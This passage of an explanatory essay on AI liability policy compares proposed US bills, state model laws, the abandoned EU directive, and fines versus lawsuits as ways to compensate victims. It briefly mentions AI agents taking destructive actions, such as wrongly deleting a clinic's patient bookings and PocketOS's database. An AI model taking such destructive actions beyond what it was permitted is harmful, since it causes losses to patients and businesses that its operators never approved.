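The AI LEAD Act would make claims easier to prove. A court could infer a design defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, without evidence of the specific defect, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. But the act would give a clinic little reason to take more care. Deploying firms would be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Even then, a firm could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A clinic that carelessly gave its agent too many permissions might therefore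 pay nothing. The duty of care in the Trump America AI Act would apply to such a clinic, because it also covers deploying firms (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is the closest to Lior's position. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would create civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents. That act could help a company hacked as Hugging Face was, but not the clinic's patients.

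Other drafts rely on regulation. The Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, with civil penalties for those that don't (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Senators have also debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its wording, the draft might also override state laws that help victims, such as California's AB 316.

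None of these reforms is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January and plan legislation on testing and on when AI companies are liable (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026). President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

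The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written model bills for state legislatures. One would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful AI systems for catastrophic harm. The group argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can't test or fix the model. Another bill would treat these systems as products and let a victim recover the whole loss from any liable company in the supply chain. That would help victims when the agent vendor can't pay the damages but the model provider can.

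The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have covered both makers and business users of AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Makers now face the new product liability directive, while claims against a clinic that uses AI depend mostly on national law. French law compensates purely financial losses more readily than German law does, so the grocer would have better prospects in France.

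### Late lawsuits and outdated rules

The main objection to relying on liability is that lawsuits are slow and small losses rarely justify them. Moffatt waited about 15 months after the chatbot's mistake for C$812, and Wolf River still has no ruling on whether Google must pay. A vendor may replace its agent several times during a case. If the driver lost $1,000 and a lawyer would cost $3,000, she won't sue. An agent that caused the same loss to 500 patients would do $500,000 of harm, and the clinic would pay no damages. Switching from negligence to strict liability would help only if it made suing much cheaper.

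Liability also works poorly for catastrophes, which no firm could pay for and which managers tend to put aside, as Ball notes.

A regulator can act before anyone is hurt and can fine a firm for many small errors at once. But rules that require particular safeguards go out of date. Haykel warns that advances in AI could make an audit's methods obsolete within weeks or months. A law requiring a person to approve every deletion would probably have saved PocketOS's database, but in a few years employees might just approve hundreds of deletions a day without checking them. Under liability, each firm can change its safeguards as agents change, without waiting for a new law.

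A law could instead set the payment for an error and let the firm choose its safeguards. American law already sets such payments for unlawful automated calls. A fixed sum for each booking that an agent wrongly deletes would make small claims worth bringing. If the average loss were $1,000 and one victim in five claimed, a payment of $5,000 per claim would make the clinic pay as much in total as its patients had lost. However, some patients would receive far more than they had lost, and those who never learned that an agent had deleted their bookings would still receive nothing.
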